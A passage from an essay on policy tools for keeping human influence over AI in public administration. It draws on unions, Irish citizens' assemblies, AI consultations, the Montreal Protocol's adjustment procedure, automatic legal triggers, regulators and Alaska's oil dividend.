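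A reporting scheme can still give a distorted picture. Suppose an agency's software wrongly refuses 10,000 claims from graduates and 25,000 from people who left school early. If 10% of the graduates and 2% of the early leavers report it, the scheme receives 1,000 reports from graduates and 500 from early leavers, which reverses the true pattern. The bigger weakness is that people only report when they feel harmed. A claimant who gets the right payment in a day has no complaint, even if nobody at the agency could have overruled the software. Reporting schemes are therefore better suited to detecting errors and mistreatment than relative disempowerment.

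### Who keeps the issue alive?

Organised groups can hold attention between crises, as the scientists and engineers who pressed for safer buildings between earthquakes did. They can also turn diffuse harm into a cause. Drunk drivers killed thousands of Americans every year in separate crashes, few of which made national news. In 1980 Candace Lightner, whose daughter had been killed by a drunk driver, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Four years later Congress passed a law that pushed states to raise the drinking age to 21, and by 1988 they all had. Campaigners against a slow loss of influence would mostly lack the grieving parents and clear culprits that the group had.

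Unions and professional bodies have members, money and staff even when the public is thinking about something else. They also understand the work well enough to notice when a human check has become a formality. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won contract rules on AI without any new law. American dockworkers won limits on automation in an early 2025 contract, after a three-day strike.

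But unions may defend jobs that no longer serve any purpose. In 1937 American railway unions won an agreement to keep firemen on diesel locomotives, which had no fires to tend. The companies eventually turned this into a public scandal about paying people to do nothing, and in 1963 an arbitration board let them eliminate about 90% of these jobs on freight trains. A rule that keeps a caseworker employed without real power to overrule the software could be discredited and scrapped in the same way. Unions will also have less bargaining power as AI replaces their members, so contracts they win in the next few years may matter more than later ones.

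### Ballots, assemblies and consultations

When the main parties avoid an issue, ballot measures let people vote on it separately, as they did on data centres in 2026. Policy matches majority opinion more often in American states that allow such votes.

Companies can use ballots too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other firms spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a California measure that exempted their drivers from a law treating many such workers as employees. It passed with 59% of the vote and barred legislators from amending it without a seven-eighths majority. An AI company with a similar budget could write its own definition of human oversight and ask voters to approve it.

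A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people to hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. Ireland has used them more than most countries. Its first, which met from 2012 to 2014, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The next had 99 citizens and a chair. Four of their proposals went to referendums between 2015 and 2018:

| Proposal | Support in the assembly | Support in the referendum |
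|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 79% | 62% |
| Lower the minimum age for presidents | 50% | 27% |
| Remove the offence of blasphemy from the constitution | 61% | 65% |
| Allow abortion (in the assembly, without restriction as to reason) | 64% | 66% |

Politicians had avoided the question of abortion for decades, but the referendum took place only 13 months after the assembly's vote. An assembly could be even more useful for an issue like AI in public administration, because its members would have time to form a view on something most people have never considered.

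The Irish successes may not transfer, however. Most voters already understood marriage and abortion, and campaigners had worked on both for years. The government also decides what happens to an assembly's recommendations, and Irish governments have delayed or ignored many of them. In 2024, after another assembly had discussed the family and care, the government put two amendments on these subjects to a vote. It had changed the assembly's proposed wording, and voters rejected both amendments, with 68% against one and 74% against the other.

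Public consultations, in which a government invites written comments, are cheaper and much more common. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three consultations on AI held in 2023 and 2024.

| Country | Submissions | Share from individuals | Main outreach beyond an official notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 510 | 36% of those published | A virtual town hall and roundtables |
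| United States | 326 | 74% | Speeches at think tanks |
| Colombia | 73 | 1% | Social media posts |

The American notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia gave people just over a week to respond, and six days after the deadline it published a final plan with the same structure and content as the draft. Australia did the most to explain what it had heard, and its government set up a temporary expert group partly in response. Its consultation coincided with the official report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated calculations to demand money from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno suggest the scandal may have encouraged people to take part.

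They judged none of the three governments responsive. They relied partly on whether governments documented what they changed, so they could have missed some influence. But even if the government had followed all 73 Colombian submissions, it would mostly have been following academics and companies. Consultations like these give the wider public little influence, but can still make people feel that they have had their say.

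### Changing a treaty in eight months

Each new law can take years, even when the public is paying attention. The Montreal Protocol avoided much of this delay by letting governments tighten its rules as the evidence improved. Still, governments responded to ozone loss fairly quickly mainly because companies had substitutes to sell.

Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the adjustment procedure:

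1. Experts regularly assess the science, the technology and the costs.
2. Governments receive any proposal for a stricter schedule at least six months before they meet.
3. They try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every member and normally takes effect six months after official notice of it.

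The original *Montreal Protocol* required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. After two rounds of adjustments, richer countries had to phase them out almost completely by 1996. Governments have since used the same procedure for other chemicals, including HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many products but still damaged ozone. In March 2007 the United States proposed eliminating HCFCs ten years ahead of schedule, and the members agreed to a faster phase-out that September.

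The procedure works only for chemicals already on the treaty's list. Adding a new one takes a formal amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it. Governments needed an amendment to control HFCs, which replaced CFCs without harming the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

| Change | Agreed | Took effect | Countries bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 adjustments | June 1990 | March 1991 | All members |
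| 1995 adjustments | December 1995 | August 1996 | All members |
| HFC amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | Only those that ratify it |

A national AI law could copy this design. For example, it could require officials to decide at least 20% of benefit refusals without seeing the software's recommendation, and let a board raise that figure after each review. In the fast scenario from the earlier timing calculation, passing a new law took eight years. If the board could act in eight months instead, the total would fall from 18 years to just under 11, and the reaction would come in time. This assumes that the law already exists and that the board is willing to use its power.

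The comparison is limited because human influence has no standard unit, whereas governments could count CFCs in tonnes. Governments had also agreed on the goal before they argued about the pace, but there is no agreement on how much influence people should keep.

### Rules that start by themselves

A law can include an automatic trigger, so that a measure takes effect when a figure crosses a threshold, without another vote. For example, a law could give displaced workers two years of retraining pay if employment in their occupation fell by 15%. Opponents have less reason to fight a measure that may never take effect, and the public doesn't have to win another vote after it has lost leverage.

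American unemployment insurance has worked partly like this since 1970, with extra weeks of benefits when unemployment is high in a state. But the usual triggers also require unemployment to be higher than it was in the previous two years. After the financial crisis of 2008, unemployment stayed high for so long that states were about to lose the extra weeks even though jobs were still scarce, and Congress had to let states use a third year for comparison. Under the rule, as in human memory, a bad situation came to count as normal once it had lasted a while. A trigger for a slow loss of human influence should therefore use a fixed level, such as the share of decisions that humans made in 2026.

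Politicians can also evade a trigger. In 1985 Congress passed automatic spending cuts that would start if the budget deficit exceeded a yearly target. Governments met the targets partly by using optimistic forecasts. Congress loosened the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990. Social Security's automatic increases with inflation have lasted much longer, probably because millions of people would notice if their cheques stopped rising. A trigger that pays people is likely to last longer than one that only restrains an agency.

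### Regulators with enough power

A standing regulator can respond to situations that nobody foresaw when the law passed. American agencies backed tobacco restrictions much more often than Congress did. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation for important decisions, which a regulator could set separately for courts, welfare and the armed forces. They also suggest checking whether an organisation could return to human decisions. A benefits agency might have to run one office without its software for a week each year to test whether staff could still do the work themselves.

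The founding law has to give the regulator enough power. The American railway regulator did not get control over rates until 19 years after it was created. In 2022 the US Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political significance, so a vague law on AI might achieve little. Regulators are also open to quiet politics, since few voters follow their decisions.

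### Owning part of the machines

If wages become a small part of the economy, people could still get an income from taxes on AI or shares in AI companies. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) favours a tax on the use of AI and argues that legislatures must pass it before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

Alaska offers some evidence on how long such an arrangement might last. In 1976, before most of its oil money arrived, voters amended the state constitution to put part of that money into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. When politicians asked in 1999 whether they could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, 83% of voters said no. But the constitution protects only the fund's capital, and in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's highest court upheld the cut.

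If the state keeps the profits from AI, it comes to resemble an oil state, though Norway has managed its oil wealth well. Paying the money to citizens and then taxing them would preserve some of the usual link between taxpayers and government. Even a fund that paid citizens generously wouldn't give them a say in how companies or agencies use AI unless its shares came with votes and citizens could influence how the fund cast them.

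### Would this give too much power to experts?

Boards, triggers and regulators move decisions away from elected politicians. People worried about losing influence might reasonably object to giving some of it to specialists, who may themselves rely on AI for their advice.

The D.C. Circuit (2006), a US federal appeals court, considered a similar objection to the Montreal Protocol. It noted that Congress had written future adjustments into domestic law in advance. But the case concerned other decisions by the treaty's members, about exemptions for a pesticide, and the court refused to treat those as enforceable law. *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006) explains that the court feared enforcing them would mean Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body. So a legislature can approve a way of tightening a rule beforehand, but it should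 say clearly which decisions will be binding.

The best reply to the objection is that elected politicians can set the goal, leave only the pace to experts, and keep the power to overrule a board by an ordinary vote. Under a trigger, the restriction would start by default and companies would have to persuade Congress to stop it. Voters would have no less power than before, and the obstacles in Congress that usually work against them would make the restriction harder to stop.

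The risk of mistaken rules is harder to answer. California's seven-eighths requirement shows that a law can be written in a way that makes it hard to correct, and the HFC case shows that even a flexible treaty can be slow to deal with a problem outside its original list. An AI law that covered benefits, loans and hiring might be tightened quickly in those areas but take years to extend to others. Expiry dates would help with rules that turn out to be unnecessary, but if a rule lapsed after ten years, the public would have to win it again, possibly with much less leverage than it had the first time. A safer design would require a review every few years and keep the rule in force unless the legislature voted to end it.
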